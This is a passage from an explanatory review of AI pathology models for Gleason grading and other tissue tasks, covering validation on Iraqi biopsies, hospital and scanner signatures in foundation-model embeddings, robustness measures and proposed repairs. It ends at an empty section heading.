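The models differ much more clearly in energy use than in accuracy. The foundation models used up to 35 times as much energy as GleasonAI. According to OwnYourAI, that figure is for Virchow2, and UNI used about 11 times as much. Every tile of a slide has to pass through the encoder, and GleasonAI's encoder is far smaller than the other two. This matters to a hospital that wants to run a model on its own modest computer.

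### 339 slides from an Iraqi hospital

Muhammad Ali and colleagues tested the models on prostate biopsies they had collected from 185 patients at PAR Hospital in Erbil, in the Kurdistan region of Iraq. The graded training slides had come from Swedish and Norwegian hospitals. In *The PAR dataset* (2025), the same team explains that many of the original Iraqi slides had faded, so the hospital's laboratory cut new sections from the stored tissue. The Iraqi results therefore do not show whether the models can cope with old slides, on which the frozen encoders had done worse in Sweden.

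An experienced pathologist at the hospital graded all 339 slides, and these grades were the main reference. A second Iraqi pathologist graded 337 of the slides.

| | GleasonAI | UNI | Virchow2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 97.1% | 98.3% | 98.9% |
| Specificity | 94.5% | 85.4% | 88.4% |
| Weighted kappa, all slides | 0.869 | 0.788 | 0.848 |
| Weighted kappa, malignant slides | 0.640 | 0.663 | 0.619 |
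| Weighted kappa, malignant slides, second pathologist | 0.602 | 0.594 | 0.616 |

On all slides, GleasonAI seems to be the best grader and UNI is clearly the worst. UNI has the highest kappa on the 175 slides that the first pathologist called malignant, but the differences are too small to mean much, because each confidence interval extends about 0.08 either way. With the second pathologist as the reference, Virchow2 comes first. GleasonAI's advantage therefore comes from the benign slides. It called about 9 of the 164 benign slides malignant, compared with 19 for Virchow2 and 24 for UNI.

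A few of these false alarms have a large effect on kappa. Benign tissue and the five grades make six categories, so a one-step error has a weight of 1/25, while calling a benign slide grade 5 has a weight of 1. UNI assigned grade 5 to 13 slides that both Iraqi pathologists had called benign, and those slides count as much as 325 one-step errors. By a rough calculation, they lower UNI's kappa by more than 0.1, which is larger than the 0.08 gap between UNI and GleasonAI.

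UNI's false alarms are still a weakness, since a pathologist would have to check each of these slides and a man might face more tests because of one. A low decision threshold doesn't fully explain them, because UNI's AUC for detecting cancer was also lower (0.916, against 0.966 for GleasonAI). But this weakness is in detection, and the Iraqi data give no reason to prefer any of the three models for grading slides that contain cancer.

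The two Iraqi pathologists also graded very differently, so a model cannot agree closely with both. The first called 164 slides benign and the second 208. The first put 97 slides in grades 2 and 3 and 41 in grade 5, while the second put 15 in grades 2 and 3 and 86 in grade 5.

### What a third pathologist saw

Muhammad Ali and colleagues separately counted the errors most likely to harm patients. In these errors, a model placed a slide in grade 2 or higher when both Iraqi pathologists called it benign, or the reverse. UNI made 16 such errors among the 337 slides, Virchow2 made 7 and GleasonAI made 5.

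A third pathologist, from Stavanger in Norway, then re-read nine of these slides without knowing the other pathologists' grades or the models' answers. At least two models had made such an error on nearly all of the nine. When the team took his reading as correct, 8 of UNI's 9 errors on these slides disappeared, as did 6 of Virchow2's 7 and 4 of GleasonAI's 5. In most cases he had found high-grade cancer where the Iraqi pathologists had seen none.

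But on three of the nine slides, GleasonAI had agreed with the Iraqi pathologists that the tissue was benign, so nobody had recorded an error. The Norwegian pathologist found high-grade cancer on all three. If he is right, GleasonAI missed high-grade cancer on four of the nine slides, Virchow2 on two and UNI on one, which reverses the original ranking of the models.

But he was far from certain. Several slides were thick and overstained, which hid the details of the nuclei, and he had trouble telling scattered cancer cells from inflammation. He described the choice on one slide as close to a coin toss. He wanted an antibody stain to confirm the diagnosis on all nine, but the study included none. He also works at a hospital that supplied some of the training slides, so his habits may be closer to those the models learned.

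Nobody re-read the other seven slides that UNI got wrong. UNI scored all seven 5+5, the worst possible grade, while both Iraqi pathologists and both other models called them benign. Most are probably false alarms, but two come from men whose other slide showed high-grade cancer when the Norwegian pathologist read it.

All three models called one slide benign, although every pathologist who read it found high-grade cancer. A hospital that used one of these models to check another would not have caught the mistake.

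On a subset of 59 slides that all three pathologists graded, the average kappa was 0.801 between the models and the pathologists, and 0.799 among the pathologists themselves. The difference was not significant, but the confidence intervals run from about 0.6 to 0.9, so the study could have missed a sizeable difference. Because the 0.801 is an average over all three models, it doesn't show whether foundation models grade better than models trained only for grading.

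The team scanned every slide on three machines, including a cheap compact scanner, and compared each model's grades across the three scans. GleasonAI was the most consistent, with an average kappa between scanners of 0.956, compared with 0.929 for Virchow2 and 0.905 for UNI. Most slides kept the same grade on all three scanners, and most grades that changed moved by one step. However, these kappas include the benign slides, and a grade can stay the same while the model's probability for it changes.

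### Who ran the comparisons

Much of this evidence comes from one research group, centred on the Karolinska Institutet in Stockholm. Nita Mulliqi and Kimmo Kartasalo, two of Clinsight's shareholders, worked on the large comparison and on the Swedish and Iraqi validations. The group built GleasonAI and also decided how to use the models competing with it.

The group has been quite open about its work. It reported results that favour the foundation models, such as their higher sensitivity, and released the Iraqi slides for others to use. Its published protocol, *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, describes the comparison with foundation models as exploratory, so the group did not set it up as a decisive test.

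Two technical choices may have put the foundation models at a disadvantage. In the Swedish and Iraqi studies, all three models received tiles in which each pixel covers one micrometre. Chen and colleagues, who developed UNI, normally use pixels half a micrometre wide, which show nuclei and small glands in more detail. UNI's encoder was frozen, so it could not adapt to the coarser images during training as GleasonAI's did. Virchow2, which was trained on several magnifications, raised fewer false alarms than UNI on the Iraqi slides. This is consistent with the coarser images having hurt UNI, though Virchow2 also learned from many more slides. The second choice affects only Virchow2, whose embedding Ji and colleagues describe as 1,280 numbers long, half the usual length.

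*Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis, 2026) has since used the Iraqi slides to test a different way of building on a frozen encoder, in this case UNI's successor, UNI2-h. It took the output of the 18th of the encoder's 24 layers and kept a separate list of numbers for each square of tissue 32 micrometres wide, rather than a single embedding for each tile. A second program converted each list into a code of 2,048 features, most of them zero. A grading network then processed the squares in their original positions, so it could use the arrangement of neighbouring areas, which attention-based pooling ignores.

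The grading network was trained on 4,048 slides from one Dutch hospital, about a thirteenth as many as the Karolinska group used. On the Leica scans of the Iraqi slides, its grades agreed with the three pathologists' grades about as well as the pathologists agreed with each other.

This result is not enough to rank the method against GleasonAI, because the Karolinska group compared its models with the pathologists on scans from a different machine, the Hamamatsu scanner. The Greek group's training labels also marked where each pattern appeared on the slide, so each slide gave more information than a single grade would. Still, the result suggests that a foundation model may need far fewer graded slides if researchers use its output differently.

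### What a frozen encoder can lose

A colour tile of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers, and UNI's embedding has 1,024, so the encoder has to discard most of the detail. Pretraining determines what it keeps, without using any information about grades. The encoder learns by matching altered copies of the same tissue, which favours features that are common and easy to recognise. The difference between a poorly formed gland and a normal gland cut at its edge may involve a few dozen cells, and nothing in the task specifically trains the encoder to preserve it.

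We can write the difference between the two kinds of training in symbols. The encoder f has weights θ, and the pooling and classifier layers, together called g, have weights φ. For a slide x with grade y, the model predicts g_φ(f_θ(x)), and the loss L measures how far this prediction is from y.

- With a frozen encoder, training minimises L(g_φ(f_θ₀(x)), y) over φ alone, where θ₀ stands for the weights left by pretraining.
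- With end-to-end training, it minimises L(g_φ(f_θ(x)), y) over both θ and φ.

For the same encoder, the best end-to-end solution fits the training slides at least as well as the best solution with the encoder frozen, because end-to-end training can leave the encoder's weights θ at their pretrained values θ₀. When the model confuses Gleason 3+4 with 4+3, end-to-end training can change both the features the encoder extracts from the tissue and how the classifier uses them.

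With few slides, end-to-end training can fit chance features of those slides, such as a stain colour, that don't help to grade new patients. With a frozen encoder, only the pooling and classifier layers learn from the grades. *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly-supervised computational pathology* (2024) also notes that models built on a foundation model need much less data. This explains why, in Mulliqi and colleagues' results, the foundation models had an advantage with few slides and lost it with many.

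In the Iraqi results, UNI did as well as GleasonAI on malignant slides but worse on benign ones. This fits less well with the idea that frozen encoders lose details needed for grading. If that were the main problem, UNI should have done worst on the malignant slides, where the fine distinctions between grades matter. Its encoder seems instead to have lacked information needed to tell cancer from tissue that resembles it.

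Frozen encoders may also preserve irrelevant detail, such as the look of a particular slide. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2026) tested whether classifiers built on foundation models learn this detail instead of Gleason patterns. Accuracy was 19.9 to 26.9 percentage points lower across slides than within the same slide, and the best encoder was right only 59.7% of the time across slides.

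But their test uses only nine slides from nine patients, so the classifier has little chance to learn which differences between slides are irrelevant. More training data seems to help a lot. According to OwnYourAI, UNI's agreement between scanners rose from 0.622 to 0.937 in one collection and from 0.577 to 0.908 in another when the classifier was trained on the full training set, with no change to the encoder.

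### Would full fine-tuning close the gap?

The models in the Karolinska group's comparisons differ in two ways. UNI and Virchow2 have general pretraining on tissue from many organs, but their encoders were frozen rather than trained on the grades. GleasonAI's encoder was trained on the grades, without that general pretraining. *Artificial intelligence-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis for reduced use of immunohistochemistry* uses the same frozen set-up. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to fine-tune UNI on the same 51,247 slides and test it against GleasonAI.

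A fine-tuned UNI would probably close much of the gap, since its encoder could then adapt to the coarser tiles and to tissue that looks like cancer. It might even do better than GleasonAI, because its encoder would already have learned more about tissue when fine-tuning began. The main obstacle is memory, because adjusting the encoder requires storing intermediate results for many tiles of a slide at once. Muhammad Ali and colleagues used non-overlapping tiles during training to save memory, even though GleasonAI's encoder is much smaller than UNI's.

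Some evidence for fine-tuning comes from magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). In *ProFound*, Wang and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model on more than 22,000 three-dimensional prostate scans from 5,000 patients, then fine-tuned it for 11 tasks, including Gleason grading. On more than 3,000 other patients, it matched or outperformed specialised models trained on the same data. This comparison is missing for biopsies. However, an MRI scan doesn't show individual glands, so a model that grades from scans relies on different features from one that grades tissue.

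Shao and colleagues' MRI model, MRI-PTPCa, published in *Nature Cancer* in 2025, was also pretrained without labels and then trained for grading. The review *Modern integrative prostate cancer diagnostics* reports a grading accuracy of 89.1% across seven Chinese centres. The model also predicted the grade of the surgically removed prostate better than the patients' biopsies did. A needle samples only a small part of the prostate and can miss the most aggressive area, while a scan covers the whole organ, so this result is weak evidence that models read tissue better than pathologists.

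MRI-PTPCa also seems to do better than specialised models, but the comparison is rough because they were tested on different cases. It reached an AUC of 0.972 for identifying men with cancer of grade 2 or higher on 1,500 public cases from PI-CAI, an MRI competition. The five best competition entries together reached 0.93 on 1,000 other cases. Both figures cover only this yes-or-no question, so they don't show how well either system tells the higher grades apart.

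Another option is to pretrain only on tissue from the organ being graded. *HistoEncoder* was pretrained on 48 million tiles of prostate tissue. Its features predicted Gleason patterns about as well as those of much larger models trained on many cancers, and it needed far less computing. It also had the smallest drop between slides in Ebbert and Della Corte's test, though the drop was still large at 19.9 points. A smaller encoder is easier to fine-tune, and pretraining it requires only unlabelled slides, which hospitals have in much greater numbers than slides carefully regraded by a specialist.

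## What changes when the image comes from another hospital?

A grading model that does well on one hospital's slides can do badly on another's. In *Evaluating Computational Pathology Foundation Models for Prostate Cancer Grading under Distribution Shifts*, Gustafsson and Rantalainen (2024) trained a grading model on top of a frozen UNI encoder, using the PANDA biopsies, which come from Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands and the Karolinska Institutet in Sweden. The model's weighted kappa was 0.888 when the training set included slides from both hospitals. When they trained it on Dutch slides alone and tested it on Swedish ones, kappa fell to 0.247.

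The Dutch collection also has similar numbers of slides of every grade, while the Swedish one has mostly benign and low-grade slides. Gustafsson and Rantalainen therefore repeated the test with equal numbers of each grade from both hospitals. The drop was somewhat smaller but still large, so most of it must have another cause. The hospitals used different scanners and prepared tissue differently. Different pathologists also graded the two collections, which may explain part of the drop.

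Adding more Dutch slides to the training set improved the model's grades on Dutch slides but not on Swedish ones. Replacing a small share of the Dutch slides with Swedish ones brought kappa close to what the model achieved when trained on Swedish slides alone. This may be why UNI performed much better in Ji and colleagues' Swedish test, where the training slides came from several hospitals.

### How the hospital becomes a shortcut

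A classifier can learn to recognise the hospital and use it in place of the disease. This happens in four steps:

1. Laboratories preserve, cut, stain and scan tissue in their own ways, which leaves traces in the image. These traces are the hospital's site signature.
2. The encoder records the signature along with the tissue. In self-distillation, both copies of a tile carry the same hospital's traces, and any trace that survives the cropping and colour changes helps the student to match the teacher.
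3. Hospitals differ in their patients as well. A cancer centre may supply mostly malignant slides and a general hospital mostly benign ones.
4. Training favours any feature that reduces the classifier's errors. In a dataset like this one, the site signature does so.

Suppose the training set has 1,000 tiles from a cancer centre, 900 of them malignant, and 1,000 from a general hospital, 100 of them malignant. A classifier could ignore the tissue, call every tile from the cancer centre malignant and every other tile benign, and be right 90% of the time. It would also score about 90% on new tiles from the same two hospitals if the mix were similar, so an ordinary test would not expose the problem.

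A real classifier would combine the hospital's signature with the tissue's appearance. Suppose the tissue in a tile from the general hospital favours cancer by 5 to 1, but that hospital's tiles in the training set were benign by 9 to 1. Multiplying the odds gives 5 × 1/9 = 0.56, or a 36% probability of cancer, so the classifier labels the tile benign. If the same tissue came from the cancer centre, where the training tiles were cancerous by 9 to 1, the odds would be 5 × 9 = 45 to 1, or a 98% probability of cancer.

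This would be justified if only a tenth of the general hospital's tiles were malignant in everyday use too. But the 9 to 1 ratio of benign to malignant tiles may only reflect how researchers put the dataset together. In that case, the model misses cancers because of a ratio that doesn't hold in practice.

BIFOLD, a research institute in Berlin, describes a case from its work on PathoROB, a public benchmark for site signatures. A model confidently labelled a tile as normal although the tissue was clearly malignant. The tile came from a hospital that the model had learned to associate with healthy tissue.

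### The robustness index

Almost every encoder records some trace of the hospital, so it is more useful to ask whether the hospital or the disease has more influence on the embedding. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, introduced a score for this, the robustness index. It is based on each tile's nearest neighbours, meaning the tiles with the most similar embeddings:

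R_k = Σ_i Σ_j 1(y_j = y_i) / Σ_i Σ_j 1(c_j = c_i)

Here i runs over all tiles and j over the k nearest neighbours of tile i. y is the tissue or cancer type, c is the medical centre, and 1(…) equals 1 if the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise. The index divides the number of neighbours with the same tissue or cancer type by the number from the same centre. If it is above 1, the disease has more influence than the hospital.

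For example, take two tumour tiles from one hospital and look at the five nearest neighbours of each.

| Neighbour | Tile 1 | Tile 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour, same hospital | 2 | 2 |
| Tumour, other hospital | 1 | 2 |
| Benign, same hospital | 2 | 1 |
| Benign, other hospital | 0 | 0 |

Tile 1 has three neighbours with the same tissue and four from the same hospital, so its index would be 3/4 = 0.75. Tile 2 has four with the same tissue and three from the same hospital. Adding the counts for both tiles gives an index of (3 + 4)/(4 + 3) = 1, which means same-tissue and same-hospital neighbours are equally common.

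De Jong and colleagues calculated the index with 50 neighbours for ten foundation models. They used 2,000 tiles of five cancer types from five centres in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of tumour slides. On these tiles, the index could range from about 1/4 to 4. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. UNI scored 0.88 and Phikon-v2, another pathology encoder, scored 0.74. A simple classifier predicted the centre from each model's embeddings with at least 93% accuracy, and the cancer type with 69–83% accuracy.

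The team classified each tile by its nearest neighbours. To find out what caused the errors, they looked at the neighbours with a different cancer that had led to each wrong prediction. There were five centres, so about a fifth of these neighbours should have come from the tile's own centre if the centre made no difference. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones came from that centre.

### PathoROB

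Kömen, de Jong and colleagues extended this work to 20 foundation models in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (2025), and *Nature Communications* published the final version in June 2026. Their benchmark, PathoROB, has about 100,000 tiles covering 28 types of tissue and cancer from 34 medical centres.

PathoROB uses a revised index that leaves out neighbours sharing both the tissue and the hospital. In the original index, each of these neighbours adds 1 to both sums, which pulls the ratio towards 1 regardless of the encoder. The revised index is SO/(SO + OS), where SO is the number of neighbours with the same tissue from another hospital and OS is the number with different tissue from the same hospital. A perfect encoder would score 1, while the example above has three neighbours of each kind and scores 0.5.

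None of the 20 models was fully robust. Ebbert and Della Corte cite the preprint's robustness scores, which range from 0.463 to 0.877, and a correlation of 0.69 between robustness and the amount of training data. According to BIFOLD, models that learn from images and text together also did well. The hospital an image came from could still be identified from the embeddings with 88–98% accuracy.

Kömen and colleagues then tested how this affects a model's answers on tasks such as classifying tiles and whole slides or retrieving similar cases. They found that less robust encoders can cause serious diagnostic errors, and that choosing a more robust encoder reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. They balanced their datasets so that the effect of the hospital could be separated from that of the disease. The index cannot predict a hospital's own error rate, which depends on how unbalanced its model's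 training data were.

*A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) identifies weaknesses in the index. On Camelyon, the part of PathoROB with lymph nodes from breast cancer patients, most tiles have only neighbours that share both their tissue and their hospital. The calculation excludes these tiles, leaving 10–46% of the total, and the excluded tiles differ between encoders.

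For each tile, Grisi and colleagues find the five nearest tiles that show the same tissue but come from other hospitals, and the five nearest that show different tissue but come from the same hospital. They compare the average distance to each group. A tile counts as dominated by the hospital if the different tissue from its own hospital is, on average, at least as close as the same tissue from elsewhere.

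| Encoder | Original index, five cancer types | PathoROB index, lymph nodes | Lymph-node tiles dominated by the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 1.2 | 0.81 | 12.9% |
| Virchow | 0.93 | 0.75 | 22.1% |
| UNI2-h | 0.93 | 0.52 | 37.0% |
| UNI | 0.88 | 0.11 | 65.1% |
| Phikon | 0.84 | 0.01 | 90.5% |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.74 | 0.02 | 93.2% |

The measures mostly agree on which encoders are better, although UNI looks much worse on lymph nodes than its original score suggests. Encoders with a larger margin also lost less accuracy to shortcuts when Grisi and colleagues trained simple classifiers on them. But even for Virchow2, the hospital dominated about one lymph-node tile in eight, which an average score does not show.

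A more robust encoder can still be less accurate. Grisi and colleagues tested a version of DINOv2 trained only on everyday photographs. Its index on the lymph nodes was 0.56, five times UNI's, but it told tumour from normal tissue with an accuracy of 92%, compared with 98% for UNI.

### Signatures within one hospital

Individual slides also leave signatures in the embeddings. All nine slides in Ebbert and Della Corte's test come from Radboud, so differences between hospitals cannot explain why accuracy differed by 19.9 to 26.9 points between testing on the same slide and testing on other slides. A classifier could identify which slide a tile came from 81% to 90% of the time using only that tile's embedding, compared with 11% by chance. Its accuracy remained high after the team removed all colour from the images, so it cannot have relied on staining colour alone.

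Some of the gap is probably biological, because tiles from one man's tumour tend to look alike for reasons unrelated to the laboratory. The study design also adds to the gap, because all 58 tiles of Gleason pattern 5 come from one slide. When the team held that slide out for testing, the classifier had no examples of pattern 5 to learn from and was bound to get all 58 wrong. Those tiles make up 27% of the slide's tiles, so the errors could account for up to 3 points of the average gap over nine slides.

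Nine slides are enough to show that encoders record which slide a tile came from and that testing on tiles from the training slides inflates results, but too few to rank the encoders or predict how often a model would misgrade patients. HistoEncoder performed best on new slides but also had the strongest slide signature, so signature strength is a poor guide to accuracy here. The published gap for Virchow2 is 20.2 points, but the two accuracies it compares, 71.8% and 47.2%, are 24.6 points apart.

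### Do bigger models solve the problem?

Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, compared twelve pathology foundation models with two older ResNet-type networks. They altered test images with noise, blur, compression and stain changes, and measured how much accuracy fell. Robustness improved with size only up to about 300–600 million parameters. Models with more than a billion did no better and sometimes worse.

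A second test used each group of similar images only for training or only for testing, so the test images looked unlike the training images. All models lost accuracy. The best foundation models, including Virchow2 and UNI2-h, lost about 0.07 in AUC on average, while some smaller foundation models and the ResNets lost up to 0.36.

These simulated differences may not resemble those between real hospitals. Phikon-v2 was among the most robust models when Yajnik and colleagues altered the images, but it is near the bottom in the tests with real hospitals. The prostate task Yajnik and colleagues used also only required models to tell cancer from benign tissue. Their results still suggest that making encoders bigger will not be enough, and the PathoROB results suggest that larger and more varied training data would help more.

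### Sarcomas stained in other laboratories

The best evidence in favour of foundation models comes from sarcomas, which are rare cancers of bone and soft tissue. In *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance*, Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to tell apart 14 sarcomas and similar-looking conditions, using 835 slides stained at one British hospital, the Royal National Orthopaedic Hospital. They tested the classifiers on 280 more of the hospital's slides and on 813 slides from a collection stained at 74 institutions. All the images came from the same type of scanner.

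The table gives the average accuracy across the 14 diagnoses. The last column shows whether results on the 813 slides improved significantly after the team added 121 slides from the same multi-institution collection to the training set.

| Model | One hospital | Many institutions | Drop in points | Significant gain from 121 added slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TITAN | 93.2% | 86.9% | 6.3 | No |
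| Virchow | 92.1% | 85.9% | 6.2 | No |
| PRISM | 88.2% | 81.1% | 7.1 | No |
| UNI2 | 93.9% | 84.2% | 9.7 | Yes |
| CONCH v1.5 | 91.1% | 73.7% | 17.4 | Yes |
| Path Foundation | 91.1% | 73.6% | 17.5 | Yes |
| ResNet50 | 82.1% | 46.6% | 35.5 | Yes |

The accuracy of ResNet50, the older network, fell by more than a third, while the best foundation models lost 6 to 10 points. The foundation models' drop was much smaller than the one Gustafsson and Rantalainen found for prostate grading. Sarcoma types may differ more visibly from each other than neighbouring grades do. The sarcoma slides also all went through the same type of scanner, whereas the Dutch and Swedish hospitals used different types.

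The 121 extra slides reduced the drop considerably for several models, though three of them did slightly worse on the original hospital's slides. This is encouraging for a hospital that wants to adopt a model, since 121 slides is a manageable number to label. However, the added slides came from the same collection as the test slides, so the experiment shows that a model can adapt to a known group of laboratories, but not how it would do at a hospital outside that group. Gustafsson and Rantalainen note the same limitation in their own results and suggest training on two hospitals and testing on a third.

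The slides from many institutions also came from different patients, whose tumours may have been harder to diagnose, so staining may not explain all of the drop.

### Repairs

The most obvious repair is stain normalisation, which adjusts the colours of all slides to match a reference slide. However, *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* found that hospital signatures remained in the embeddings after normalisation. Kömen and colleagues combined normalisation with corrections to the embeddings. Ebbert and Della Corte report that even this combination did not stop models from losing accuracy across centres, although BIFOLD says such repairs can substantially reduce the risk.

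One simple correction is to subtract each hospital's average embedding from the embeddings of all its tiles. Vanchhay, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination*, tried this on 5,036 stomach slides from five Korean hospitals, training on four hospitals and testing on the fifth until each had been the test hospital. The correction needs no diagnoses, and ten slides from a new hospital were enough to estimate its average.

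The correction had only a small benefit. In one of the models, the mean AUC for distinguishing malignant from normal slides was 0.820 without the correction and 0.827 with it, a difference that could be chance. AUC rose at four hospitals and fell at the fifth, from 0.860 to 0.850. The best version of this model still had an AUC of 0.79 at one hospital and 0.88 at another.

Adversarial training removes the hospital more aggressively. In Zhang (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models*, the encoder stays frozen and a small trainable network, the adapter, converts its embeddings into new ones. Two classifiers then use the new embeddings, one to predict the disease and the other to predict the hospital. The total loss is

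L = L_disease + λ·L_hospital

The hospital classifier learns as usual, but the program reverses the sign of its training signal before passing it to the adapter, so the adapter learns to make the hospital harder to recognise. The number λ sets how strongly the reversed signal affects the adapter. The hospital classifier is not needed after training.

An earlier preprint, *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models* (Zhang, 2025), reports results for two types of breast cancer at four hospitals. With UNI2-h, the AUC for recognising the hospital fell from 0.96 to 0.51, which is close to chance, while accuracy for the type of cancer stayed at 92%. With Phikon-v2, the AUC for the hospital fell less, from 0.99 to 0.76.

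These results show that the adapter can prevent a classifier from identifying the hospital, but a newly trained classifier might still identify it. The results also don't show that diagnoses become more accurate at a new hospital, because the preprint used the same four hospitals for training and testing. The 2026 paper reports that the method works particularly well on data from outside the training domain.

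Researchers can also retrain the encoder. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) did this for ten encoders and raised their average PathoROB index from 0.72 to 0.87. UNI2-h improved from 0.54 to 0.90 on the lymph nodes, although none of the five hospitals that supplied them had contributed to the fine-tuning. The encoders' average score on 63 slide-level tasks, some of them tumour grading, also rose slightly, from 54.9 to 56.6. All four researchers work for Waiv, the company that developed the method, but a second team has since reported a similar effect. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), every encoder's index rose, mostly towards 0.9, though TCGA tiles grouped slightly less well by cancer type.

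Fine-tuning looks like the most promising of these repairs because it has to be done only once for each encoder and it raised robustness without an overall loss of accuracy. However, a higher robustness index does not necessarily mean more correct grades. Nobody has yet repeated Gustafsson and Rantalainen's test on these fine-tuned encoders, by training in one country and grading in another.

### Can a repair remove the disease as well?

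Subtracting a hospital's average embedding works well if hospitals have a similar mix of patients, but it can do harm if they don't. Suppose an embedding is a single number, 0 for benign tissue and 10 for malignant tissue, and hospital B's staining adds 3 to every embedding.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tiles that are malignant | 20% | 80% |
| Benign tile | 0 | 3 |
| Malignant tile | 10 | 13 |
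| Hospital average | 2 | 11 |
| Benign tile after subtraction | −2 | −8 |
| Malignant tile after subtraction | 8 | 2 |

Before the correction, a classifier with its threshold at 5 would have classified the tiles from both hospitals correctly. After it, a classifier trained at hospital A would set its threshold at 3, halfway between −2 and 8, and would call every malignant tile from hospital B benign. The correction removed a difference of 3 due to staining but added one of 6 due to the patients. If half the tiles at each hospital had been malignant, it would have removed the staining difference exactly and added no other.

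Adversarial training carries a similar risk. If one hospital treats most of the aggressive tumours, aggressive-looking tissue helps identify the hospital, so the adapter can make the hospital harder to identify by discarding some of the features that distinguish high grades from low ones. The disease classifier counteracts this to a degree that depends on λ. In prostate cancer, the model could grade a specialist centre's grade 5 tumours too low.

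De Jong and colleagues expected this problem. They doubt that anyone can remove the hospital's influence afterwards without introducing bias, because patients differ between centres and the features that encode the hospital probably overlap with those that encode disease. Zhang's preprint cannot show whether they are right, because all its patients were white women aged 60 to 79, so many of the patient differences that might have caused bias were absent.

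It is unclear how much of a site signature comes from the patients. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026) attributes the signatures to a mixture of biological and technical differences but does not separate the two. In brain MRI, the patients seem to matter little. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) removed the effects of age, sex and diagnosis from several models' outputs, and 95% to 99.8% of the site signal remained in the deep layers. Even an untrained network revealed the site. But MRI scanners leave different traces from tissue stains, and the analysis could remove only the patient differences that the hospitals had recorded.

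It is safer to compare images of the same tissue, because any differences must then be mostly technical. Chai and colleagues have made a suitable collection. They took one tumour of each of 14 types, cut it into thin neighbouring sections and sent these to 30 British hospital laboratories for staining. In two-dimensional plots of the embeddings from UNI2 and TITAN, the slides did not group by laboratory, though such plots can miss weaker differences between laboratories. However, UNI2's embeddings did form three groups within each diagnosis, one for each scanner the team used.

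## What changes when only the scanner is different?

Comparing a model's results at two hospitals cannot show how much of its error comes from the scanner, because the hospitals also differ in their patients, staining and pathologists. Scanning the same glass slide on two machines isolates the scanner's effect. The cells, the stain and the correct diagnosis stay the same, but each machine has its own optics, camera and software for colouring, sharpening and compressing the image. If the model then gives a different answer, the scanner is almost certainly the cause. Researchers can count these changes without knowing the right answer for any slide, so disagreement among pathologists doesn't affect the count.

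The effect of changing only the scanner matters to any hospital that replaces its scanner or runs more than one, and to developers who test a model on one scanner and sell it to hospitals that own another.

### 384 breast tumours on five scanners

The most detailed test of this kind comes from Thiringer and colleagues. They took one slide from each of 384 breast cancer patients at a Stockholm hospital and scanned it on five machines: two Grundium models, a Philips scanner and two Hamamatsu scanners of the same model. The Hamamatsu pair is a control that shows how much two scans differ when the scanner model stays the same. The team then ran all 1,920 images through 14 frozen encoders, 13 built for pathology and one ResNet trained on everyday photographs.

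They first tested the embeddings alone. For each slide, they averaged the tile embeddings from one scanner and searched for the most similar of the 384 slides on another scanner. The match rate is how often this search returned the same slide, which would happen about 0.3% of the time by chance. Between one of the Grundium scanners and the Philips scanner, the match rate was 81.8% for CONCHv1.5 (the successor of CONCH) but only 25.8% for Phikon-v2. With Phikon-v2, then, about three-quarters of the tumours scanned on one of these machines most resembled a different patient's tumour on the other. Between the two Hamamatsu scanners, every encoder matched nearly all the slides.

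Virchow2 was among the least stable encoders on several of these measures, although it had the best robustness index in de Jong and colleagues' hospital test. The hospital test is easier, because an encoder does well if it keeps tumours of the same type close together. In the Stockholm test, all the slides show breast cancer, and the encoder has to keep one patient's tumour apart from 383 others, so a much smaller shift can cause a mismatch.

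Thiringer and colleagues then trained classifiers on breast cancer slides from TCGA and tested them on the Stockholm slides. Three classifiers predicted whether the tumour had oestrogen receptors, progesterone receptors or HER2, a protein that some breast cancer drugs target. A fourth distinguished Nottingham grade 1 from grade 3, and a fifth chose among all three grades. The team trained each classifier ten times on different random subsets so that the result would not depend on a single run.

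### Agreement between scanners

To measure how often the scanner changed a classifier's answer, they used Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two raters. Here the five scanners play the part of the raters:

κ = (P − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P is the share of scanner pairs that lead to the same answer, averaged over all tumours, and P_e is the share expected by chance.

Suppose a model classifies 100 tumours, each imaged on five scanners, and half of its answers are positive. For 80 tumours, the answer is the same on all five scanners, and for the other 20, it differs on one scanner. Five scanners make ten pairs, and six of those pairs agree when the split is four to one. The average agreement between pairs, P, is therefore 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92. Because half of the answers are positive, the agreement expected by chance, P_e, is 0.5, and kappa is 0.42 / 0.5 = 0.84. Even with a kappa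 this high, one patient in five could get a different result on one of the scanners.

In the Stockholm test, kappa ranged from about 0.4 for Phikon-v2 on HER2 to 0.85 for CONCHv1.5 on oestrogen receptors. The low figure is compatible with high agreement because only 8.8% of the tumours were HER2-positive. If a model calls 9% of the images positive, its results from two scanners agree 84% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.4 means that they agree about 90% of the time. The ResNet was also fairly consistent on HER2 despite its poor AUC, so consistency alone does not show that a model is useful.

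These kappas are lower than those between scanners in the Iraqi cohort, but the Iraqi figures are weighted and come from models trained on far more slides.

### The same ranking with different decisions

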